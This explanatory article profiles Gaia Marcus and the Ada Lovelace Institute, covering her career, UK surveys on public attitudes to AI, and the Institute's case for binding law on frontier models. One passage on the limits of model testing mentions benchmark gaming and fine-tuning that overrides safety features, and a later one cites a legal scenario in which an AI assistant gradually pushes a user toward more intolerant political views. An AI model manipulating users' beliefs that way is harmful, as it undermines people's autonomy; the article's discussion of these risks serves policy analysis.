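# Gaia Marcus and the Ada Lovelace Institute on Public Attitudes to AI and UK Regulation

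## Who is Gaia Marcus, and what does the Ada Lovelace Institute do?

Gaia Marcus is the Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and data affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for research on education, welfare and justice, founded the Institute in 2018 and funds it. Since Marcus took over in June 2024, the Institute has surveyed the UK public about AI, pressed the government for binding law on the most capable AI models and studied how public services use AI. Marcus has a history degree and a master's in human rights. Before 2024 she worked in charities and then the civil service, mostly on improving how they used data.

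### Work in charities

Marcus told the New Statesman in a June 2025 interview, *Gaia Marcus*, that her first "real job" was as a social network analyst at the Royal Society for the Encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a London charity. Social network analysis here means mapping who knows whom and who can turn to whom for help. Marcus worked with local communities to turn that research into projects on wellbeing and social connection. She also led research for the RSA's Connected Communities programme, according to *Policy Fellowship for Gaia Marcus*, a page from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

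At Centrepoint, a charity for homeless young people, Marcus delivered the first national helpline for young people who were homeless or at risk of homelessness, and the UK's first open data source on youth homelessness. She then became Data Strategy Lead at Parkinson's UK, where she drew up a plan to improve the charity's data and its staff's data skills.

### The National Data Strategy and after

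In June 2018 the minister in charge of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced that the UK would have a National Data Strategy. The UK government's *National Data Strategy open call for evidence* (2019) describes its aim as unlocking the power of data across government and the economy "while building citizen trust in its use". Marcus became head of the strategy at the department.

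Marcus was in the job by the spring of 2019. She spent a few days in Cambridge as a policy fellow at the start of May, and on 14 May she spoke on the strategy's next steps at the seminar recorded in Westminster eForum's *Priorities for the National Data Strategy* (2019). The call for evidence opened on 10 June, and the government published the strategy on 9 September 2020. In October Marcus was still presenting it to officials, and the slides are in UKAuthority's *National Data Strategy* (2020). So she led the work from the evidence-gathering up to publication. The aim of building trust may not have been hers, because it dates from the 2018 announcement and she may not have been in the job then. The finished text was also government policy, with a minister's foreword, so it is poor evidence of what Marcus herself believed.

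The UK government's *National Data Strategy* (2020) rested on more than 100 written responses and on 20 roundtables and workshops, with over 250 organisations represented. It named four things that held back good use of data. Records were often in poor shape, too few people had the skills to use them, they did not reach the places that needed them, and people had to be able to rely on others to use them responsibly. From these it drew five "missions":

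- unlocking the value of data across the economy
- a data regime that would be both "pro-growth" and trusted
- better use of data inside government
- secure infrastructure
- the flow of data across borders

The government wanted people to have confidence in how others used data about them, because it worried that mistrust could overshadow the benefits of using data. It was at least as worried about data being used too little. Oliver Dowden, the minister who signed the strategy's foreword, called data and its use "opportunities to be embraced, rather than threats against which to be guarded", and Marcus's slides repeated the strategy's claim that withholding data can harm society.

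That differs considerably from the Institute's current warnings, published under her name, that governments pursuing growth may weaken protections. The two positions are compatible, since a civil servant carries out ministers' policy and a person can want both more data use and stronger safeguards. Still, the earlier position makes it hard to portray Marcus as simply disliking the technology.

The questions Marcus took to Cambridge are a better guide to her own interests at the time. She asked what the internet giants' business models were doing to society, giving addiction and the radicalising of public debate as examples. She also asked how a national government should deal with monopolies larger than itself, and how to consult the public on an unfamiliar subject, given that officials would have to teach people about data before asking what they thought of it. One model she had in mind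 was Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights, which went through two rounds of public consultation. In a blog post for her department, quoted in *National Data Strategy* (Dymond-Green, 2020), Marcus wrote that the strategy had to be "as open and collaborative as possible" to succeed.

After the strategy, she became Head of Engagement for Civil Service Reform at the Cabinet Office. She then moved to the UK's Office for National Statistics as Deputy Director for the strategy of its Integrated Data Service, which gives government analysts and accredited researchers ready-to-use data so that they can combine records from different departments. The service followed on from her earlier work, because the 2020 strategy had promised a shared data platform for government, as CLOSER's *The UK National Data Strategy* noted. She had probably left by July 2023, when *Transforming data usage across government*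 (Horton, 2023) named Dominic Hale as the service's deputy director of strategy.

Her last government post was in the Spatial Data Unit of the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, the ministry that dealt with local government and regional inequality. There she worked on getting data into policymaking and oversaw work to help local areas with their own data, including partnerships with combined authorities led by elected mayors.

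### The Institute

According to ITPro's *Ada Lovelace Institute appoints first board members*, the Nuffield Foundation started the Institute with a five-year grant of £5 million. Most of the partners listed in the article were learned or research bodies, such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, but they also included techUK, the trade association of British technology companies.

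Marcus is the Institute's third leader since 2019. Carly Kind became Director that year and left in February 2024. Francine Bennett, a data scientist who had been an early Google employee and founded a machine-learning company, served as Interim Director and then returned to the board. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced Marcus's appointment on 2 April, saying that the Nuffield Foundation had chosen her after open recruitment. Her International Growth Centre profile, IGC's *Gaia Marcus*, and her Cambridge profile still listed her as Director in August 2026. She has also taken on outside roles, including a seat on the programme board of Smart Data Research UK (2025), a publicly funded research programme.

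The Institute describes itself as independent of government and industry. This is true of its core funding, but it has some links to both through its board and project funding. An Oversight Board leads the Institute's strategic development, is responsible for its long-term survival and advises on research questions. The Nuffield Foundation appoints the board's members. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board* listed three who joined together: the philosopher Shannon Vallor, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture, and Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of models that the Institute wants the law to cover. Some projects also receive public money. UKRI, the government's research funder, paid for the programme that included the national survey behind the Ada Lovelace Institute's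 *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

None of this is evidence that a company or a minister has steered the findings, and the Institute's calls for binding rules hardly suit either. The Institute's own aims are a better place to look for bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025–28* (2025) lists the kinds of change it seeks, including changes in law and in how people in politics and the media think and talk about AI. Because the Institute measures public opinion and also uses it to campaign for policies, it has a stake in the results. That is a reason to read its question wording closely and to compare its results with other people's.

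The Institute's methods fall roughly into two groups, one of which is research with the public. This includes surveys, which put fixed questions to a sample chosen and weighted to match the population. The 2025 survey had 3,513 respondents. It also includes public deliberation, in which a much smaller group hears from experts, debates the issue and then gives its view. Survey results can represent the whole country, but many respondents give an opinion on something they have barely thought about. People in a deliberation have thought about the issue, but by the end they are no longer typical of the public. Marcus raised this difficulty in 2019 about consulting people on data.

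The other group is legal and policy analysis. The Institute examines draft laws and government plans, works out whom they would protect and proposes changes. It also brings officials, companies, academics and campaigners together to discuss such proposals. By its own account, this work has influenced the EU's AI Act, the rules on biometrics (technology such as facial recognition) and the design of Covid-19 contact tracing.

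The institute has four objectives for 2025 to 2028. It wants to find out what people would count as "AI in the public interest", a phrase it thinks companies have sometimes exploited to justify their own decisions. It will gather evidence on AI in public services, where it thinks too few evaluations have been published. On regulation, its guiding principle is that at each step from building a model to using it, whoever is best placed to manage a risk should have the power and a real incentive to do so. The last objective concerns the concentration of power in a few large technology companies, and what governments could do to spread it.

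### How the UK governs AI

Much of the argument about regulation is about foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used to build many different products. They are also called general-purpose AI. "Frontier AI" means the most capable foundation models at a given time.

The UK government has a body for testing such models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with the Ada Lovelace Institute. It was not set up as a regulator and started without statutory powers (powers given by an Act of Parliament), so it relied on companies to let it examine their models.

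The UK's general approach to AI regulation comes from a white paper, a statement of government plans, that the Conservative government published in March 2023. It proposed that existing regulators apply common principles, such as safety, fairness and transparency, in their own fields, with no new AI law or AI regulator. BusinessCloud, a technology news site, gave the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority as examples of these regulators. The EU was meanwhile writing a single law for AI. There is a decent case for the British approach, because a regulator that already understands workplaces or financial markets can judge an AI tool in its setting, and principles are easier to revise than statutes when the technology changes quickly.

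The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the plan had gaps. Its July 2023 briefing, *Regulating AI in the UK*, made 18 recommendations to the government and to the Foundation Model Taskforce, the team that later became AISI. The institute objected that some uses of AI, including those in policing and central government, fall outside the reach of any regulator able to apply the principles properly. It also objected that people harmed by an AI system might have no workable way to complain or get compensation. Foundation models make the first problem worse, because one flaw in a model can appear in a recruitment tool and a bank's chat assistant at the same time, while a regulator responsible for one sector sees only the final product.

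All this happened before Marcus took over. The fuller report that accompanied the briefing, also called *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), built on work the Institute had done in 2021, so its position on regulation was already settled when she arrived. The Labour government took office a month after she did. It inherited the white paper's approach and had itself promised a bill on the most powerful models.

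### Marcus's outlook

Marcus has mostly contributed a way of presenting the case. In the New Statesman interview, she described three worries. The first was reliance on a small number of technology companies at most steps of the AI supply chain. She said these companies are "largely marking their own homework" and also set the terms on which politicians discuss AI. The second was that organisations adopt AI faster than anyone can govern it, and she named deepfakes, AI assistants and facial recognition. She thought this was more serious in public services because people cannot easily opt out of them. The third was that AI capabilities would advance unevenly and disrupt jobs, relationships and trust in information. She expected progress in areas like quantitative reasoning, but less in the productivity gains that companies promise. She made that forecast in mid-2025, and AI has advanced a lot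 since then.

Asked for examples of AI serving the public good, Marcus named better weather forecasts, speech-to-text and translation, and the two 2024 Nobel prizes to which AI had contributed. But she objects to generalising from such cases to AI as a whole. "Tools alone aren't solutions", she said, because how well a tool works in a public service depends on the systems and people around it, and the underlying data is often not good enough. After giving evidence to a parliamentary science committee, Marcus (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that people use the successes of narrow AI systems, built for one task, to justify investment in generative AI, which produces text and images. She added that AI trial projects do not fix old computer systems.

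She took a similar view of the future in her signed note in the 2025 strategy. She described three views of AI, as a constant companion that takes over drudgery, a threat to human existence, or a clever novelty, and predicted that each would prove incomplete on its own. She noted that experts disagreed about how to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work, and about whether it was possible at all. She left open whether big changes would come within years or decades. Her case for regulation therefore depends on whether the systems already in use work, for whom, and who gets to decide, rather than on a forecast. That makes it easier to defend against people who doubt the more dramatic predictions, but less useful for deciding how urgently to act on the most capable models, where timing matters a great deal.

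In June 2025, Marcus wanted reassurance from ministers that "the brakes work". In support, she cited the Institute's finding that 72 per cent of the UK public say laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

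## What do people in the UK say they want from AI and its regulation?

The 72 per cent figure that Marcus cited comes from a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran in late 2024, a few months after she became Director. They ran an earlier version in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. These two surveys and a shorter poll from late 2025 are the Ada Lovelace Institute's main evidence on what the public wants. They are more informative about which uses of AI people like than about what kind of law they would support.

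### How the Institute ran the surveys

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports on a 2022 survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain. The survey covered 17 uses of AI, from unlocking a phone to autonomous weapons, and the researchers split the list between respondents. On average, people thought the benefits outweighed their concerns for 10 of the 17. Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, explained in a presentation also titled *How do people feel about AI?* that splitting the list made it harder to pick out the views of smaller groups, which already tend to get lost in a national average.

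For the 2024 survey, described in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, the researchers cut the list to eight uses and asked everyone about all of them. Six came from the 2022 list: driverless cars, robotic care assistants, facial recognition in policing, and AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, loan repayment risk, or the risk of cancer based on a scan. The new ones were mental health chatbots and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT.

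The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) supplied the respondents from its Opinion Panel. According to its report *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, NatCen recruits the panel from people already picked at random for other studies, so nobody can sign up just because they have strong views on AI. NatCen invited 5,650 members, and 3,513 took part between 25 October and 24 November 2024, a response rate of 62 per cent. Most answered online, but 222 people, including some who don't use the internet, answered by phone. The 62 per cent leaves out everyone who refused the original study or didn't want to join the panel, so the true response rate is lower.

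The researchers also oversampled some groups, inviting more people from them than their share of the population and then weighting the answers to correct for it. The sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. The target was 380 for each ethnic group, but the panel had only 353 Black members. With 198 respondents, a percentage can be about seven points too high or too low by chance.

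### Which uses people like and which worry them

Almost everyone had heard of driverless cars (93 per cent) and facial recognition in policing (90 per cent), and 61 per cent had heard of LLMs. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit. Most opinions about this use of AI are therefore first reactions to a description in the questionnaire.

Ninety-one per cent of respondents called facial recognition in policing beneficial, compared with 86 per cent for AI in cancer scans. There is little sign in these figures that most people want the police to stop using facial recognition, though Marcus may be right that its use has grown faster than its governance.

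Opinion differed a lot by ethnicity. Police facial recognition concerned 57 per cent of Black respondents and 52 per cent of Asian respondents, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The 18-point gap between Black respondents and the public is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 198 Black respondents. Black respondents were also more concerned about welfare assessment (71 per cent, against 59 per cent overall).

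In its press release, the Ada Lovelace Institute oversimplified the findings by saying that underrepresented groups were more concerned about AI and saw less benefit in it. About 80 per cent of both Black and Asian respondents thought LLMs were beneficial, compared with 63 per cent of the public. The summary fits people on low incomes better, since they rated nearly every use as less beneficial than the public did, but even they were slightly less concerned than average about LLMs.

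Respondents could also tick specific benefits and worries from a list. They most often chose speed and efficiency as benefits. Their most common worries were that professionals would rely on AI too much, that it would make mistakes and that nobody could tell how it reached decisions. For welfare, 60 per cent worried that AI would be worse than an officer at considering individual circumstances. For robotic care assistants, 82 per cent worried that patients would miss out on human contact.

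These lists produce high numbers. Only 39 per cent said they were concerned about police facial recognition, but 57 per cent ticked over-reliance on it as a concern. People will apparently tick a worry they don't feel very strongly, and the 72 per cent comes from the same kind of list.

Concern about AI has grown since 2022, while views of its benefits have barely changed. Concern rose most for welfare assessment, from 44 to 59 per cent. The Institute reported a rise for all six uses that were asked about again, but NatCen reported a rise for five, excluding driverless cars, which already worried people most.

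### The net benefit score

To compare benefit with concern, the researchers calculated a net benefit score for each use. According to *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of NatCen's British Social Attitudes report that uses the same survey, respondents rated each use as very, fairly, not very or not at all beneficial, then rated their concern on a matching scale. Numbering the answers from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very) and subtracting concern from benefit gives a score between −3 and +3.

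Suppose a respondent thinks mental health chatbots are fairly beneficial (3) but is very concerned about them (4). Her score for chatbots is 3 − 4 = −1. She thinks AI for cancer scans is very beneficial (4) and isn't very concerned about it (2), so her score for cancer scans is 4 − 2 = +2.

The published scores are averages of such differences. Cancer scans scored 1.34, police facial recognition 1.17 and LLMs 0.38. Robotic care assistants were almost balanced at −0.07, and mental health chatbots scored −0.56. The two highest scores had fallen since 2022, from 1.58 for cancer scans and 1.23 for facial recognition.

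This average doesn't distinguish people who find a technology both very beneficial and very worrying from people who see little benefit and have little concern, since both score 0. It also leaves out people without an opinion. Among the most right-wing third of respondents, 1,029 out of 1,078 had a score for facial recognition, but only 807 had one for mental health chatbots.

Sippy and colleagues also compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third:

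| Use of AI | Left-wing third | Right-wing third |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 |

People on the left and right differ most over AI in welfare and policing, where the state uses it to make judgements about individuals. For example, 63 per cent of people on the left worried that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45 per cent on the right.

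Some of the smaller figures in the pre-release version of the Institute's report are unreliable. Its summary says benefits outweighed concerns in 2022 for five of the six AI uses that the survey repeated, but its main text says concerns already outweighed benefits for welfare assessment that year. It gives the share of people uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives as "two-thirds (63%)", although two-thirds is 67 per cent. It also says the 7 per cent who have used a mental health chatbot represent about two million people, but 7 per cent of the UK's 68 million is nearly five million. The headline results aren't affected, because they match the Institute's press release.

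### Does the public want a new law?

The 72 per cent figure comes from a question about what would make people more comfortable with AI. Respondents could choose any number of eight options, and 72 per cent chose laws and regulations that would ban some uses of AI and set rules for the technology as a whole. The next most popular options were a procedure for appealing to a human against an AI decision (65 per cent) and information about how AI had reached a decision about a person (61 per cent).

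Respondents could find a law reassuring without demanding a new one. The option didn't mention the laws that already apply to AI, such as those on data protection and discrimination, and it combined banning some uses with guiding all of them. Respondents also didn't have to give up cheaper services or faster progress to choose it. Fewer people chose a more specific option. Only 58 per cent of the left-wing third and 55 per cent of the right-wing third ticked assurance from a government regulator.

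The question could also understate support, because someone already comfortable with AI might favour a law and still not tick the box. I wouldn't use the 72 per cent to estimate support for an AI bill, which could be higher or lower, but it is good evidence that most people find legal limits on AI reassuring.

Marcus quoted the figure accurately in her New Statesman interview, but others have overstated it. The Institute's press release went on to describe "strong public demand for laws, regulation and action on AI policy". NatCen reported on its summary page that 72 per cent of people supported laws to regulate AI, though in a later press release it again said that laws would make people feel more comfortable. The trade publication Computer Weekly ran the headline *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*.

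In questions that dealt more directly with regulation, 88 per cent of respondents said it was important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. That is closer to support for statutory powers, though few people seem likely to object to it. Asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 58 per cent chose an independent regulator and the same share chose the companies developing it. Half of respondents didn't feel that current decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27 per cent did.

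Sampling error could explain a difference of two or three points, but not the rise from 62 to 72 per cent. Changes in the survey are a more serious problem. The 2022 survey left out Northern Ireland, had a differently composed sample and asked people about a different set of AI uses, which could have affected their later answers. The Institute calls such comparisons "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence". Opinion probably did move towards regulation, but the shift may have been larger or smaller than ten points.

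Support for laws and regulations didn't depend much on politics. Sippy and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the left-wing third of respondents and 70 per cent of the right-wing third said these would reassure them. Income and digital skills mattered more. After allowing for age, education, ethnicity and politics, people with higher incomes had about 70 per cent higher odds of saying so than people with lower incomes, and the difference between people with higher and lower digital skills was similar. This is awkward for the Institute's argument, because people on low incomes are more worried about most uses of AI but less likely to say that laws would reassure them. They may doubt that a law would protect them, but the survey had no question about this.

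### The late-2025 poll

The Institute commissioned another poll in late 2025, this time surveying 1,928 UK adults only about regulation. It seems to be the Institute's most recent national survey. Hersey (2025) noted in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the results came out a day after the technology minister had in effect ruled out a general AI bill.

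Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, an opinion piece by one of the Institute's associate directors, gave the main results:

- 89 per cent said it was important that AI is regulated independently.
- 89 per cent agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down.
- 84 per cent were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs before the public's.
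- 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI, even if this meant lighter rules.

Parker concluded that there was a "severe misalignment" between the public's priorities and the government's. Nuala Polo, the Institute's UK public policy lead, made the same argument in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. That article describes the first result as 89 per cent support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, which is more specific than Parker's report.

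Some of these questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Survey researchers have long known that this format inflates agreement, because some people say yes to almost anything that sounds reasonable. The statement about safety is also easy to agree with because it doesn't specify what would count as proof that a product is safe, and "slows things down" is vaguer than a concrete drawback such as waiting two more years for a better cancer test.

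But a habit of agreeing can't explain the whole pattern, because it should also have raised agreement with the statement about keeping up with other countries, and only 38 per cent agreed with that. So the public probably does lean towards caution, even if less strongly than the 89 per cent figure suggests. The other 62 per cent didn't necessarily disagree about keeping up with other countries, since some of them may have had no firm view. Parker also wrote that less than a quarter of people disagreed with prioritising UK AI companies over more powerful foreign products, but she didn't say how many agreed, and some of the rest may also have had no firm view.

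### What other polls found

A better test is to make people choose between two things they might want. In a 2024 poll for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, 39 per cent preferred to move fast and stay at the frontier, and 43 per cent preferred to develop AI responsibly at the expense of speed, far below the earlier 89 per cent.

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) also used forced choices but got a very different result. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for the study in December 2025, asking them to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies. On each policy, more respondents chose safety, by margins that Stone put at between three to one and seven to one. Opinion may have shifted in the year or so between the polls. The wording probably matters too, since staying at the frontier sounds more attractive than economic opportunity with weaker safety. Stone's study is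 the strongest outside support for the Institute's position, because its respondents couldn't agree with everything.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants the UK to adopt AI faster, worked with the polling company Ipsos, whose *What the UK thinks about AI* describes a random-probability sample of 3,727 British adults interviewed in May and June 2025. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025), 39 per cent of respondents saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent saw it as an opportunity. Among people who had never used AI, 56 per cent saw it as a risk, compared with 26 per cent of weekly users. Using AI might make people less afraid of it, but people who are less afraid are also more likely to use it, and a single poll can't separate the two effects.

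Ipsos also found that opinions depended on the use: 40 per cent were comfortable with AI that personalises training for employees, while 56 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that monitors their performance. This agrees with the Ada Lovelace Institute's results, even though the think tank behind the poll has different aims. But the two projects weren't entirely separate, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* lists Helen Margetts as an author, and she also co-wrote the 2024 survey report.

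Evidence on trust in government is mixed. In a survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) between November 2025 and March 2026, 75 per cent of respondents were comfortable with the public sector using data, and 54 per cent were comfortable with businesses doing so. In a poll for the innovation charity Nesta, covered in TechRound's *Public don't trust tech companies, reports find*, only 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. People may well trust public bodies with their data but doubt their ability to run AI.

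Polls from 2026 suggest that the worry has continued. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impact. A June survey of 2,055 adults for RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, found people becoming more cautious. In September the Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026), which combined a representative poll with public deliberation, found that the public saw large potential benefits in health AI but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption.

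Despite public concern about AI, half of Britons were using it every week by October 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. That complicates the Institute's warning that a lack of trust will hold back adoption, at least for tools that people choose for themselves. It is weaker evidence about welfare assessments or police cameras, because people can't opt out of those.

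## What law do Marcus and the Institute want for the most capable AI models?

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By the start of December 2026, the government hadn't introduced an AI bill. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants that bill, but would go well beyond what Labour promised. It would put duties on organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, and give public bodies the power to keep unsafe models off the market.

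### The promised bill

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, was vaguer than the manifesto. According to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill*, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models.

Marcus responded the same day in a statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024). She welcomed the commitment and asked for a bill early in the Parliament. She said voluntary promises from technology companies were "not good enough" because only law would give developers and deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) a reason to comply and regulators the power to act.

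Marcus called rules for the most advanced foundation models urgent but "only the first step". The framework she described would also cover live facial recognition by the police, AI in the public sector and AI at work. It would put AISI on a statutory footing, give regulators more powers and money, and let people find out how AI affects them and seek redress. A law that broad would take longer to write than the one in the manifesto, and more organisations would have a reason to oppose it. The government could meet her requests for both speed and breadth only by legislating in stages.

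The first stage never came. Michael Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the following year (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT.

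Marcus had meanwhile commented on an existing law, the EU's AI Act, which puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet those duties. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the third draft to 11 March 2025.

In her response for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Marcus said the drafters had considerably weakened the safeguards since the first version, by narrowing the range of risks and apparently cutting back protection for whistleblowers. She approved of changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from independent external assessment. But she thought the draft mostly consisted of things companies already did or had promised to do, so it would help them comply without raising standards much. She still wanted the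 EU to go ahead, because it could strengthen the code later.

She also argued that the burden would be small. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted about 25 models that the rules on the most serious risks would cover, and the drafters expected those rules to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at any time. Complying would cost those companies a small fraction of what they spent on computing power to train a model. This is the best guide to the kind of frontier AI law Marcus would accept as a start, one that applies to a few large companies, with outside assessment and regular updates.

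Her main analogy was less convincing. She compared foundation models to car engines, and said that regulators set safety standards for engines instead of certifying every vehicle built with them. But carmakers in the EU and the UK need approval for each type of vehicle as well. A year earlier, the Institute had also used engines to make nearly the opposite point: engineers can test an engine with some confidence because they know how people will use it, whereas nobody knows how people will use a foundation model.

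### Why the Institute thinks model tests are not enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute made that earlier argument in *Safety first?* (2024), a blog post from the month before Marcus took over. It made the argument more fully in *Under the radar?* (2024), for which researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society.

Most tests of foundation models are either benchmarks or red teaming. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a standard set of questions. In red teaming, people attack the model to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to talk it into giving dangerous instructions. The Institute thinks both are useful for learning what a model can do, but doubts they can establish whether a product is safe.

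One reason is that developers can game the tests. A company can train its model on the benchmark's questions, which the Institute likens to seeing the exam paper in advance, or choose the tests on which its model does well. Another is that models change, so AISI could test one version while the public uses another. A business that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on specialised data, can unintentionally override the original safety features.

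The deeper objection is that safety depends on how people use a product. Suppose AISI finds that a model refuses to help make weapons, and a company then builds an app on it that advises patients about their medicines. The app's safety depends on whether it has information about the other drugs a patient takes and whether patients check with a pharmacist, neither of which the weapons test covered.

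Another problem was that AISI's access to models was voluntary. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to let AISI test their latest models before release. By May 2024, according to press reports that the Institute cited, three of the four major developers had failed to provide this access for their newest models. When AISI did get access, it could usually prompt the model but couldn't examine the training data. It also had no power to delay a release, whatever it found.

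A law could fix the access problem but not the problem of context, because a regulator with complete access to a model still wouldn't know how patients would use the medicines app. The Institute therefore wants AISI to develop tests of actual products with the regulators responsible for each sector.

There is some tension between the two 2024 publications. In the blog post, the Institute wanted regulators to have the power to refuse to approve a model, arguing that testing means little without it. But in the report, it ranked mandatory testing or licensing before release as the least workable of three ways for regulators to use current tests. Exploring risks ranked first and investigating a particular company second.

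The Institute argues that a regulator needs the power to block AI models before good tests exist. Drug companies run proper trials because regulators can reject a drug, and AI companies would have a similar incentive to test their models properly. That is plausible, but in the early years the regulator would have to either block models on weak evidence or rarely use its power.

### Who would have to do what

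The Institute's proposals are spread over several documents. Put in order, from building a model to selling a product based on it, they look like this:

- Developers would have to give AISI and regulators access to their models, training data and documentation, including estimates of energy and water use and information on labour practices.
- Independent assessors, perhaps certified, would test models too. Regulators could keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them.
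- AISI and sector regulators would test products in the settings where people use them.
- AISI and regulators could block a model or product that seemed too unsafe, or take it off the market later.

The Institute hasn't said precisely what "too unsafe" means. *Safety first?* gave voice-cloning systems as its example, because criminals were already using them for fraud. These systems are often not frontier AI. People who have lost their voices also use them to speak, so a regulator would need a rule for weighing such benefits against the fraud.

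The Institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that an AI regulator might cost more because of the skills and computing power involved. To fund it, the Institute suggested fees or levies on the industry, as in finance and pharmaceuticals.

In October 2025, Birtwistle described a milder version to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said Parliament could start with transparency rules for the largest companies, which it would need in any case. It could then pass a framework law like the Automated Vehicles Act, which set up institutions first and left detailed standards until later. Ministers could have reserve powers to remove products, without necessarily requiring approval before release. Six weeks later, his colleague Imogen Parker asked for AI to be "safe before sale", which sounds like a much stricter rule.

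He also complained that the government had narrowed AISI's scope from safety to security and dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. If AISI gained statutory powers but kept its current scope, it would therefore not examine much of what the Institute wants it to.

### Who would be liable for harm

Birtwistle told the committee that organisations deploying products built on a foundation model can't audit the model for flaws such as a tendency to discriminate. He therefore wanted duties on companies further up the supply chain. He also thought liability rules would "probably" need adjusting so that companies had a reason to manage risks after a product went on sale.

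Shortly afterwards, the Institute published *The Regulation of Delegation*, a legal analysis of AI assistants by the law firm AWO. It concluded that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants cause, as MLex reported in *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). In one of its four scenarios, described in Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, an assistant gradually reinforces a user's political beliefs until they become more intolerant.

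By contrast, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules could largely deal with AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). An AI system can't be liable, so a court has to decide which person or company is.

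The two bodies were partly answering different questions. The taskforce asked whether someone harmed by AI could have a claim under private law. The Institute also considered whether people could use their rights in practice, and Birtwistle said an earlier AWO analysis had found redress expensive and unlikely to succeed. The political scenario also describes a harm to society that is hard to turn into a claim by one person. "No meaningful protection" is probably too strong for an ordinary case of negligence, but the taskforce's conclusion doesn't mean most victims would get compensation.

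The disagreement matters most in contracts. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarised the taskforce's view that businesses can divide up risk and limit liability as they see fit. It added that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue, which the Institute took up in its report *Risky Business*. Suppose a housing association accepts a developer's standard terms, which cap what the developer will pay. If the association carelessly relies on the AI's wrong advice and a tenant is harmed, the tenant may be able to sue the association under English law. The association may then recover little from the developer and bear most of the cost, even though it couldn't inspect the model.

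### The argument that regulation speeds adoption

Parker used the same point in December 2025 to argue that regulation would help the government get the wider use of AI it wants. Organisations buying AI can't "get under the bonnet" of the models, she wrote, so they can't judge the risks. Major insurers, unsure what courts will decide about foundation models, were trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. Risk then passes from technology companies to public bodies, and from them to local services and frontline staff, so cautious buyers hold back.

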